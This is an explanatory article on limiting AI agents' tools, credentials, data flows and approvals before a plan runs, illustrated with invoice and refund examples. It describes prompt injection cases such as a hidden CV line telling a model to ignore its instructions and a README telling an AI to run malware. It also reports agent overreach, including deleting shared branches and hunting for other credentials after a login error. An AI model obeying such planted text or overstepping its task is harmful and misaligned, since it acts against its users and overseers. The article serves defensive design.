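# Constraining an AI agent's plan before it runs: removing capabilities, replacing tools, limiting data and requiring human approval

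## What can be changed in an agent's plan before it runs, and why

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. The software developer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Tools make an agent both useful and risky. An agent with a payment tool can send money to pay a bill, whereas a chatbot can only give bad advice about the bill, which a person can ignore.

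An agent's plan consists of the steps it proposes and the tool, inputs and data that each step uses. An organisation can change the plan before any of it runs in four main ways: remove tools that the task does not need, replace a risky tool with a safer one, limit where each kind of data may go, and require a person to approve any dangerous steps that remain. These changes happen at the alignment stage, when the organisation brings the plan into line with the user's request and with its own rules. AI researchers mostly use "alignment" to mean trying to give a model goals that match people's, largely through training, but here it means changing the plan without changing the model.

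### From a request to a tool call

Suppose an office manager types "Pay this month's invoice from Halden Press" into an assistant. The request first goes to the harness, the software that offers the model tools and carries out or refuses its calls to them. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines the harness more broadly, to include the loop itself and the management of the model's context. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools, each with its name and expected inputs. This office's list has six tools: search mail, read mail, send mail, delete mail, look up a supplier and make a payment.

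The model outputs a structured request containing the name of a tool, here the mail search, and its inputs, here "Halden Press invoice". The search has not run yet. Anthropic's guide for developers, *How tool use works*, states: "The model never runs anything on its own". The harness reads the request, runs the search and sends the results back to the model, which then outputs a request for the next tool. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason.

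For the invoice, the plan might be to search the mail, open the right message, read off the amount and the account number, and pay. Some agents write out these steps at the start. Others produce them one at a time, so there is never a complete plan. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats a separate planning component as optional. Either way, the harness normally receives each step as a request and can intervene before the step runs.

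The gap is narrower for some tools. Anthropic runs web search and certain other tools on its own servers, and the call has usually finished by the time the customer's software receives it. The customer's main decision is whether to switch the tool on beforehand.

In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, browsers and databases that the agent acts on) and from the platform (the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent). The distinction is useful because an office that rents a model usually cannot retrain it, but can often decide which tools the harness offers, which login each tool uses and which actions need a person's approval. Liu recommends evaluating the model and harness as a pair, since the same model can behave quite differently in a different harness.

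### The four changes, and what they are not

For the Halden Press request, removal means the harness leaves the tools for sending and deleting mail off the list, because paying a bill needs neither. Replacement swaps a payment tool that accepts any account number for one that pays only suppliers in the company's register. Later evidence shows that agents often pick a more powerful tool than the job needs. A data limit lets the bank details reach the payment service but keeps them out of emails and web searches. With an approval checkpoint, the harness holds the payment until the manager has seen the payee and the amount and pressed a button.

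*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's widely used list of security risks, describes a similar case. A personal assistant is meant to summarise incoming mail, but the developer chose a mail plugin that can also send messages. An attacker writes an email that gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP offers three remedies: a plugin that can only read mail, a login to the mail service that permits only reading, and a rule that the user must review each outgoing message and press "send". Either read-only remedy stops the forwarding by itself, but the review works only if the user checks what is about to be sent.

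Constraining a plan is different from training the model. Training matters a great deal because a better-trained model proposes fewer bad steps for the harness to catch, but it doesn't limit what can happen when the model proposes one anyway.

Other measures apply while the agent is working. OWASP lists logging and rate limits, which cap how many actions an agent can take in a given time, among the measures that reduce damage without preventing it. For example, a company can use a log of forwarded emails to find out what it has lost, but only after the emails have been sent.

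Some of an agent's actions are easier to undo than others. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers explain that they let their programming agent edit files inside the user's project without a special check because version control keeps the changes open to review. That seems a sensible trade-off. But emailing a customer list to a stranger can't be undone, so constraints on the plan are worthwhile mainly for steps like that.

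### Where the harm comes from

The same Anthropic engineers keep an internal log of their agents' misbehaviour and sort dangerous actions by cause. Some are honest mistakes, where the agent assumes that a shared resource is a test copy, or that somebody else's branch of a code project is its own, and misjudges how far the consequences will reach.

Other actions are overreach, where the agent understands the goal but goes beyond the task it was given. One user asked for a clean-up of old branches, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. Another agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Overreach is hard to spot because it looks like competent problem-solving. The line between overreach and a mistake is not always clear, and the harm can be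 the same either way. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest name, which might have belonged to a colleague.

In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the agent will read, so that the agent acts for that person instead of its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The consequences are greater when the model has tools. Dehghantanha describes a coding assistant that downloads a popular project and finds a sentence in its introductory file, addressed "To the AI", telling it to fetch and run a malicious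 program. In the office example, the planted line would be in the invoice and might read, "Our bank details have changed."

David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Prompt injection has lasted because a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, including both the manager's request and the stranger's invoice. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and should concentrate on making it rarer and less damaging.

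Anthropic lists one more cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own, but wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. The engineers point out that the defence in every case is to block the action, so the cause matters less for constraining the plan than one might expect.

It is less clear how much weight each cause deserves. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has since replaced its 2025 list with a new edition that draws on thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection is still first and excessive agency is now third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency was previously sixth, and that practitioners fear prompt injection more than the recorded cases alone would suggest. The incidents in Anthropic's log,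 by contrast, happened without an attacker, so an organisation that doubts anyone will attack its invoice assistant still has reason to constrain it.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Two ideas behind the four changes are decades older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege.

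Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access by default and to list what they permit. If the designer forgets to list a legitimate action, the system refuses it and somebody soon complains, whereas an action missing from a list of forbidden ones goes through, perhaps unnoticed. This is a reason to start an agent with no tools and add those the task needs.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, apply these rules to agents. In their design, one long-lived agent keeps the user's personal profile and never communicates with outside services. For each task, it starts a temporary agent that receives only the data the task requires and exists only until the task ends. In their example of a trip to Paris, a compromised flight-search tool returns a result containing an instruction to authorise a $500 payment. The design aims to prevent the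 attacker from obtaining either the payment or the user's card details.

The principle of least privilege, published in 1975, is difficult to apply to agents. It requires giving a program only "the least set of privileges necessary" for its job. An engineer can work this out once for an ordinary program, because its job is fixed. An agent gets a new job with every request, in ambiguous everyday language, and its plan changes as it learns new facts, so the privileges it needs must be worked out again each time.

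A program with excess authority can cause harm even when it works as intended. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

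The compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the engineers who licensed it, and it had no way to keep them apart. Hardy's colleagues tried more elaborate rules. New permissions opened holes in programs that had been secure, new restrictions broke legitimate ones, and the conditions for opening a file eventually needed fourteen logical operators. Hardy's preferred solution was a "capability" in an older technical sense, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a particular file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write its debugging output only where the user's own ticket allowed. (In connection with agents, the word has a looser meaning: anything an agent is able to do because a tool or credential allows it.)

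The invoice assistant has the same flaw as the compiler if its payment tool accepts any account number. The number comes from the invoice, which anyone could have written, while the authority to pay comes from the company. A tool that accepts only entries in the supplier register limits payees to those chosen by someone with the right to choose them. The tool could still pay an inflated amount, which is one reason to keep the approval checkpoint as well.

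Cyber security agencies from five countries describe the same pattern in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An insider without special rights asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

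David C thinks the analogy understates the problem. Engineers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so a designer should assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the model can call. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between developers that when a model processes content from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that reads a stranger's email would then have only the privileges the company would give the stranger.

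### An instruction and an enforced limit

If the office writes "Never pay an account outside the supplier register" into the prompt, a good model will usually comply. But the model reads that rule as text, alongside the invoice and everything else it is given, and an unusual case or a well-placed sentence in the invoice may lead it to break the rule. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

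An enforced limit applies after the model has produced its request. If the harness does not offer a payment tool, text injected through an invoice may still lead the model to call one, but the harness has no such function to run, so it cannot make the payment however persuasive the text is. The OWASP GenAI Security Project recommends that the systems behind the tools enforce limits too. In its example, a shopping assistant's database login can read the products table and do nothing else, so the database will reject any attempt to change a record.

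Some harnesses have a second model review each proposed action and allow or block it. The harness enforces the decision, but the second model can misjudge an action, just as the first can.

Enforced limits apply even when there is a good reason for an exception. If Halden Press is a new supplier, the register-only tool will refuse a bill that the manager wants to pay. This is over-blocking: refusing a step that the task needed and that the harness should have allowed. Too much of it will tempt people to switch the limits off.

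Limiting a tool also does not necessarily limit what the agent can do. An agent without a payment tool can still make payments if it has a command line, which lets it run almost any program, and access to a banking password in a configuration file. Anthropic had a similar problem with its programming agent. Many users had set blanket permissions for the command line, so the engineers now suspend such permissions when the automatic checks take over. They concede that their list of dangerous permissions will never be complete. Before removing anything, an organisation has to know what the agent could do with each remaining tool and credential.

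## Writing down the plan and rating the risk of each step

In an invented example, an online shop receives about 200 refund claims a week by email and wants an agent to handle them. For each claim, the agent would (1) read the customer's email, (2) look up the order, (3) read the payment record, (4) pay the refund, (5) email the customer and (6) delete the handled email. At the end of the week, it would (7) post a summary to a chat channel that the shop shares with an outside contractor. The order lookup uses a tool that can run any command in SQL, the standard language for querying and changing databases, on the shop's live (production) database.

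A manager who typed "Process this week's refunds" would not know from the request that the job involves the contractor or the live database. The shop needs the steps in writing before it can decide what to change.

### Planning first or one step at a time

The simplest way to get a written plan is to use an agent that produces one before it does anything else. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes this design, called plan-then-execute. A planner, usually a strong model, turns the request into a list of steps in a fixed format that gives each step a description and a required tool. An executor, which can be a cheaper model or ordinary code that turns each step into a tool call, then carries out the steps. Before the executor starts, a verifier (a person, another model or a set of rules) can inspect the plan and reject it.

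Many agents instead choose each step after reading the result of the previous one, a pattern called ReAct, short for "reason and act". This makes the agent flexible, but nobody can review the sequence of steps beforehand. The shop can still check which tools and logins the agent has before it starts, and the harness can check each call just before it runs. With a full plan, a reviewer can also check the order of the steps and how data passes between them, and might notice that the agent would read payment records shortly before it posts to a contractor.

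A full plan has gaps too. It can include the step "refund the amount on the order", but not the amount, because the agent hasn't read the order yet. The harness still has to check the sum and payee when the agent makes the call. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an expert review the whole plan in high-stakes work, but they warn that a model can produce "convincingly wrong" plans that mislead even experts.

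Planning first also gives some protection against prompt injection. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that a ReAct agent reads untrusted text immediately before it chooses its next action. If the plan is already fixed, a customer's email cannot add a step to it, though it can still affect what happens within a step. In an example from Del Rosario and colleagues, an agent plans to find a company report online, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website cannot change that plan, but can get a phishing message into the summary.

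*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach with Baya, an agent that turns each request into a Python program before it sees the live website. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks on test websites. A ReAct agent that could use the sites' programming interfaces completed 66.7%, and one that had only a browser completed 55.1%. In a separate security test, hidden instructions hijacked the two ReAct agents in 16.2% and 25.5% of cases but never hijacked Baya.

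These results favour planning first, with reservations. Baya averaged 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 and 60 for the ReAct agents, and the researchers had to compile a documented list of operations for each website by hand. About half of Baya's lead over the browser-only agent disappears when the ReAct agent can also use the programming interfaces. Another agent, which works step by step but hides untrusted content from the model, also resisted every attack, but the researchers tested it on only one site.

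Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find an email from the boss "and do whatever it says to do". The steps depend on the email, so the agent can't plan them before reading it. An earlier analysis found no tasks like this in WebArena, the set of web tasks that Chow and colleagues drew from, but such tasks are probably more common in an office. In *Kaer* (2026), a study of replanning in teams of agents, a system called ControlValve completed the fewest tasks with two of the three models tested, because its strict checks rejected steps whose need became clear only during the work.

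The refund job suits a plan written in advance because every claim goes through the same steps, although a model has to interpret each customer's email. If the shop's agent can only work one step at a time, the shop could run it on copies of old claims and use the log of its tool calls as a draft plan. The log might miss steps that the agent takes only for unusual claims.

### What to record for each step

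For each step, the written plan should include:

- the tool
- the arguments, meaning the inputs that the agent gives the tool
- the credential, meaning the login that the tool uses and what it permits
- the data that the step reads
- the data that it sends out, and to whom
- whether the shop can undo the step, and how

The risk of a tool call depends on its arguments, because one tool can do both harmless and dangerous things. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when small models should hand work to larger ones, therefore rates each call and not the tool as a whole. It puts searching a calendar in its lowest risk tier and deleting a recurring event in its highest. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the severity of agents' actions, rates an email as more severe if the recipient is outside the organisation.

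A step's arguments can also make it look safer than it is. An SQL command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, warn that it may call a function that does more than read. The plan should therefore record the credential. If the refund agent's database login can change any table, the shop should assume that step 2 could change any table, whatever command the agent intends to run.

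People also tend to overestimate how much they can undo. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state. Someone must have a complete record of that state, the agent's account must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring the old state may destroy later work. In their tests, an agent edited a file, somebody else edited it further, and restoring the saved original erased the later edit every time. Similarly, the shop would lose today's orders if it repaired a damaged orders table from last night's backup.

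Some tools come with labels that help to fill in the record. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to outside systems. Its maintainers stress that these labels are only hints, since a developer can label a tool read-only when it deletes files. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into risk levels, which differed from their own draft ratings for 118 of the tools. The hints don't indicate whether a change can be reversed, or how difficult that would be.

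### Three levels of risk

The shop can use this record to rate the risk of each step. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests rating every tool low, medium or high based on factors such as whether it can change data, whether its actions are reversible and how much money is involved. To adapt this to a plan, the shop can check whether it can undo each step, whether anyone outside the shop will see the result, and whether money or anything else of value changes hands.

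- **Low:** The step changes nothing, or only something that the shop can easily restore. Nobody outside sees it and no value moves.
- **Medium:** The shop can put the result right at a known and limited cost, or the step opens sensitive records, such as payment details, without sending them anywhere.
- **High:** The shop cannot reliably undo the step, or outsiders will see the result, or value moves.

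The most serious answer decides the rating. Doubtful cases take the higher level because an unnecessary precaution wastes some of the shop's effort, while a step rated too low may run with no precaution at all. Waghmare and Sufi apply a similar rule in their five-level scale, where any tool call that the software doesn't recognise counts as irreversible.

| Step | What decides the rating | Rating |
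|---|---|---|
| 1. Read refund emails | Changes nothing; emails contain mainly names, order numbers and complaints | Low |
| 2. Look up orders with any SQL command | The tool could alter or delete live records | High |
| 3. Read payment records | Changes nothing, but opens sensitive data | Medium |
| 4. Pay refunds | Money leaves the shop | High |
| 5. Email customers | Outsiders receive the message and the shop cannot recall it | High |
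| 6. Delete handled emails | The deletion may be permanent | High |
| 7. Post a summary to the shared channel | The contractor can read it | High |

Some of these ratings depend on details. A pharmacy should rate step 1 higher because its customers may write about their illnesses. The rating for step 6 drops to low if the tool only moves emails to a bin and the shop can recover them, but somebody has to check that first. Step 7 is easy to underrate because posting to a work chat feels like an internal action.

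A step can be rated high even when it is unlikely to do serious harm. An email telling a customer that the refund is on its way is irreversible but almost always harmless. Step 5 is rated high because, as the plan stands, the agent can write anything to any address. Waghmare and Sufi also distinguish reversibility from harm, pointing out that an action someone can reverse or compensate for may still do serious harm in the meantime.

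### A numerical score: AURA

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a more detailed method. AURA assesses an action along several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility, and in one or more contexts, such as an untrusted website. A language model gives each combination of dimension and context a risk score between 0 and 1. AURA then adds up the scores using weights:

γ = Σ_d u_d Σ_c p(c|d) × s(c,d)

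Here s(c,d) is the score for dimension d in context c. The weight p(c|d) reflects how much that context matters within the dimension, and these weights add up to 1 for each dimension. The weight u_d reflects how much the dimension matters. Dividing γ by the total of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100. Under the sample thresholds, the system automatically approves actions scoring below 30, adds safeguards to those scoring 30 to 60 and refers anything higher to a person.

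In the worked example, an agent is about to submit personal details to an untrusted website to open an account. Consent scores 0.80, autonomy 0.72 and reversibility 0.55, and the overall score is 58. The agent therefore pauses, asks the user which email address to use and verifies the user's identity before it submits the form.

Averaging the scores can hide one serious problem. Suppose a refund payment scores 1.0 for reversibility, because the shop can't get the money back, and 0.1 on each of four other dimensions. With equal weights, the average is 0.28, so the overall score is 28 and the system approves the payment automatically. AURA also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread, and Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review when one or two scores dominate, but its sample thresholds use only the average. The three-level scale avoids this problem because the most serious answer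 decides the rating.

AURA shows which dimensions contributed most to a score, which helps in choosing a safeguard. However, its precise numbers are based on a language model's judgements, and Satta Chiris and Mishra give a worked example but do not test whether the scores predict harm.

### Harmless steps that add up

Rating steps one at a time misses some dangers. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), which presents a method for testing agents before release, describes an agent that searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each action is common in programming work, but together they let a stranger's code run on the user's computer.

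The refund plan has several such combinations. Step 1 brings in text from strangers, step 3 opens payment records and step 7 sends text to an outsider. A stranger could therefore send a fraudulent email telling the agent to include customers' bank details in the weekly summary. Steps 4 and 6 are also riskier together, because the agent pays a claim and then deletes the email that would show whether the claim was genuine.

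Dividing the work among several agents doesn't necessarily help. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that a group of agents can together carry out an action that none of them could alone. Checking each call against its own rule isn't enough either. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes how individually authorised calls can add up to more access than anyone who wrote the rules intended.

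Chen and Cong (2025), in *AGENTGUARD*, made an early attempt to find such combinations automatically. They ask the agent's own model to do the searching, since it already knows what its tools can do. The process has four phases:

1. The model lists its tools and proposes sequences of calls that might be dangerous.
2. It writes test cases for those sequences and runs them in a controlled environment to see which ones cause harm.
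3. A second component writes rules to block the harmful sequences.
4. The model runs the tests again to see whether the rules work.

Chen and Cong built the prototype at a hackathon and tried it on one programming agent, which used GPT-4o. The model at first refused to help, then proposed attacks that used tools it didn't have, until the researchers told it to list its real tools first. It wrote working test cases most of the time, but only a few of the security rules could be applied, because many referred to file labels that didn't exist.

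GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably write better rules. A more lasting concern is that AgentGuard assumes the model will report every dangerous sequence it can find. The model may miss some, and a compromised model might hide others.

A step's risk rating can also rise because of what the agent has already done. In Waghmare and Sufi's software, once an agent has read data, any later call that could send data out counts as irreversible unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have paused that action in all 29, whereas a simpler rule based on reading and writing would have caught 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. The improvement is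 large for nine extra requests, but it depends entirely on treating web page fetches as a possible way for data to leak. The recordings also came from only one model.

A person can do much of this by hand for a short plan. Seven steps make 21 pairs, and the reviewer can check whether data from one step in each pair could end up somewhere harmful in the other. Longer chains, such as the one from the fraudulent email to the contractor's channel, usually show up as two linked pairs.

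### How well a model can do the rating

A company with hundreds of tools may want a model to label them by what they do, such as read, delete, send or spend. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how reliable this is. Yan collected 538 tools and had three people independently label 120 of them, and their labels agreed closely. Yan used 20 of these tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test the model.

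The model identified the main action correctly for 90.0% of the 100 tools, but its full set of action labels matched the people's for 69.0%. If a payment tool also emails a receipt, for example, and the model labels it only as spending money, a rule about sending messages won't apply to it.

Yan then simulated a standing rule of "never" for each type of action. With the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending cases with low confidence to a person reduced the misses to 11% but increased the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. It did not help more because the model was usually confident even when it was wrong, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

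Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate on an ordinary collection might be lower. But none of the descriptions was intentionally misleading, as an attacker's would be. Yan concludes that the labelling is "not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own". That seems right, because one missed payment tool could cause a loss.

Repeating the labelling can reveal some doubtful cases. Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them received different action labels on different runs. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) uses three models to rate tools on a five-level scale and has people review the cases where the models disagree widely. A company could do the same and give any disputed tool the higher rating until someone reviews it.

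Judging whether an action is reversible may be harder than judging what it does. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings in Waghmare and Sufi's collection, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and kept 75, raised 67 and lowered six. Some of the differences came from unstated assumptions, such as who could carry out the recovery. The shop should write down the reason for each rating, as in the table, so the next reviewer can see what it assumed. There are only seven steps, so a person who knows the shop's systems should make the final decision on each one.

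### Why removal comes first and approval last

Five of the seven steps are rated high-risk. If the shop required a person to approve every high-risk call, the agent would ask for approval 801 times a week, 200 times each for database lookups, payments, emails and deletions, and once for the summary. Nobody would read all these requests carefully. Participants in Yan's user study saw only a handful of requests and still approved many actions that went beyond the task.

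The shop can avoid most of these requests by changing the plan first. Removing the deletion step eliminates 200 of them, and replacing the SQL tool with one that can only look up an order eliminates another 200. Keeping customer data out of the shared channel makes the summary safer, regardless of who approves it. The approver can then concentrate on the payments and any other steps that are still dangerous.

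Workplace safety has a similar order of preference. *Hierarchy of Controls* (2016), from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), starts with eliminating a hazard, then substituting something safer, then adding engineering controls such as barriers. Administrative controls, such as rules for workers, and protective equipment come last. According to NIOSH, the earlier measures are more effective because they work "without significant human interaction". The same reasoning applies to agents, because an approval checkpoint depends on someone noticing the problem every time.

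The order also saves work, because the shop could otherwise spend a week designing a safer deletion tool before realising that the job didn't need one. Data limits come after replacement because the shop needs to know which tools remain before deciding what data each may receive.

The order is a default, and the shop can make an exception when following it would take too much work. The summary goes out only once a week, so having a manager read it before it is posted might be easier than building a filter for the channel. But the shop should still start by asking which steps it could drop. Deleting the emails is an obvious candidate, since customers get their refunds either way.

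## Removing capabilities the task does not need

A confused or hijacked agent can still empty the inbox after the shop drops the deletion step from the refund plan, if the harness still offers a delete tool and the mail login still permits deletion. To remove the capability, the shop has to take away the tool, the permission behind it, or preferably both. It can do this in the credential or the agent's role, for a whole task or a single step.

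### Where to remove a capability

A limit in the credential is the hardest to get around, because the outside service itself rejects the action. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose, instead of a shared login. Otherwise, the shop might not be able to tell which agent had sent a payment, and it couldn't lock that agent out without locking out the others.

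These credentials need maintenance. Amazon Web Services tells companies to remove unused permissions every quarter (*AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*) and recommends temporary credentials that expire automatically (*AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*). Even a well-maintained credential rarely grants exactly the permissions a job needs, because services bundle permissions together. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) counted 79 operations in Gmail's programming interface but only ten permissions covering them.

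A role is a set of permissions for one kind of work, such as handling refunds. Roles need little maintenance because they change only when the work does. Microsoft advises building them around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than teams or departments. But a role still includes every tool the work might require. If one refund in fifty involves a replacement order, the agent can also place orders during the other forty-nine. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* therefore treats the role as an upper limit and narrows the agent's permissions further for each task.

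The harness can limit an agent's tools to those the task needs by choosing them after it receives the user's request and before the agent reads anything from outside. An early example is the tool filter in AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection in which agents work with simulated bank, travel, office and Slack accounts while attackers plant instructions in the content. The filter asks a model which tools the request needs and removes the rest. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, found that it let more attacks through than their own system and also prevented more legitimate work. They attribute this to the filter ignoring the arguments passed to tools. If a task involves emailing Alice, the filter must either keep a tool that can email anyone or remove it and make the task impossible.

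*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) moves this kind of limit into the kernel, the core of the operating system. In its experiment on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, the kernel connects the agent only to the functions each task needs. This enforcement is strong, but the list of functions comes from AgentDojo's reference solutions. A shop has no reference solution for a new request, so a person or a model has to work out the list.

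If the limit applies to the whole refund job, the payment tool is available even while the agent is reading a fraudulent email, because the job includes paying refunds. The harness can instead limit the tools at each step, recomputing the list before every call and withholding the payment tool until the agent has finished reading the email and checked the order. This requires much more preparation, because the harness needs a description of what every tool does and a way to track the task's progress.

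Removing tools at any of these levels does not restrict the inputs to the tools that remain. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits three popular kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent receives, but none checks the values in each call by default. A shop that removed every tool except the one for refunds would still need to add its own check that a refund didn't exceed the price of the order.

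### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, set out a detailed method for limiting tools at each step, called Risk-Aware Causal Gating. It starts with a contract for every tool:

t = (d, R, E, c, ρ, α)

Here d is a description of the tool, R is the set of facts that must hold before it can run, E is the set of facts it makes true, and c is its cost. The risk level ρ is low, medium or high. The last item, α, lists the authorisations needed before the harness offers the tool. For a tool that sends email, R might include "a draft exists", E would include "email sent", and α would be "recipient confirmed".

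The harness keeps a set s of the facts established so far. Before each step, it searches for a sequence of tools that leads from s to the user's goal, and picks out the tools in that sequence that could run next. The agent sees a low-risk tool straight away. It sees a medium- or high-risk tool only if the tool is admissible, which means:

R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s

A tool's preconditions and authorisations must all be established facts before the agent can see the tool. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the agent never sees the tool for sending mail, because no path to a summary includes sending. If the user asks for a reply instead, sending is on the path, but the tool stays hidden until the recipient has the necessary confirmation.

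If the harness recorded "recipient confirmed" because a stranger's email contained those words, the stranger could unlock the sending tool. Iyer and Babu therefore allow only trusted sources to establish an authorisation: user confirmation, a verification tool or a system check. Tools that copy or summarise outside content can add other facts to s, but never an authorisation.

When the next useful tool lacks an authorisation and nothing else can move the task forward, the harness offers the lowest-risk tool that can obtain it, such as one that asks the user to confirm the recipient. If several authorisations are missing, the harness obtains them one at a time. If no trusted source can supply a missing authorisation, the harness offers no risky tools and reports that it needs a person's help. An agent with an incomplete contract might therefore get stuck, but it won't go ahead without permission.

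This can easily go wrong, as it does in the contracts from Iyer and Babu's own experiment, where reading an email counts as a trusted step that establishes both "recipient confirmed" and "deletion approved". They explain that the confirmation comes from verified information about the message, not its text. That makes some sense for a reply, where the agent needs to know who wrote, but little for a deletion, since opening an email is no evidence that anyone wants to delete it. A company that uses this method should have someone other than the author of the contracts check what each authorisation proves.

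### What the experiment shows

Iyer and Babu tested the gate on 182 tasks, using 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. Of the tasks, 102 were ordinary. They designed the other 80 so that a risky tool would look useful before the agent was authorised to use it. They wrote three injected instructions for each of these 80 tasks, which made 240 injection trials for each method of choosing tools.

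The agent in the main experiment was a simple program that followed every injected instruction if it could see the required tool. This is a harsher test than one with a real model, which might refuse the instructions.

| How the harness chose the tools | Risky tools visible at each step (average) | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 26.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
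| Any tool that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| Only tools on a path to the goal | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed all 182 tasks under each of these methods. The keyword filter removed about nine-tenths of the risky tools, but every attack still succeeded because it kept the tools that matched the task, and those were the ones the attackers wanted. An organisation that measures its progress by the number of tools it has removed could easily overestimate that progress.

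Iyer and Babu also compared the last two methods in the table using seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. With every model, 25% of the injections succeeded under the path filter and none succeeded under the gate. The gate used about 17% more tokens, mostly because of the extra steps to obtain authorisations.

The zero is almost guaranteed, since an agent can't call a tool that the harness won't run. The gate also blocked the attacks without preventing any of the legitimate tasks, which is more informative, but this depended on the settings. The method also penalises risky tools when it compares routes to the goal, and when Iyer and Babu set this penalty too low, the agent failed half of the tasks that required authorisation.

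The path filter failed on 25% of the special tasks because Iyer and Babu had built a shortcut into 20 of the 80, where a risky tool reached the goal in fewer steps. If they had built shortcuts into 40, the figure would presumably have been 50%, so it doesn't show how often such shortcuts occur in real work. They also wrote all the contracts themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with the mistakes a company would make when describing hundreds of its own tools. They acknowledge these limits and name AgentDojo as one of the independent tests they still need to run.

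In a further 240 trials, the injected text could forge an authorisation. The attack's success rate rose from zero to 25%, the same as without the gate. It went no higher because the harness still withheld tools that were not on a path to the goal. Withholding tools would do little to protect the refund agent, because paying money is part of the goal of every claim. The shop's order system would have to authorise each refund, and a customer's email stating that "your manager has approved this" must not count as authorisation.

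### Who writes the rules

Risk-Aware Causal Gating requires someone to write and check contracts for every tool. Several other systems reduce this work by having a model write the rules or by taking them from an existing source.

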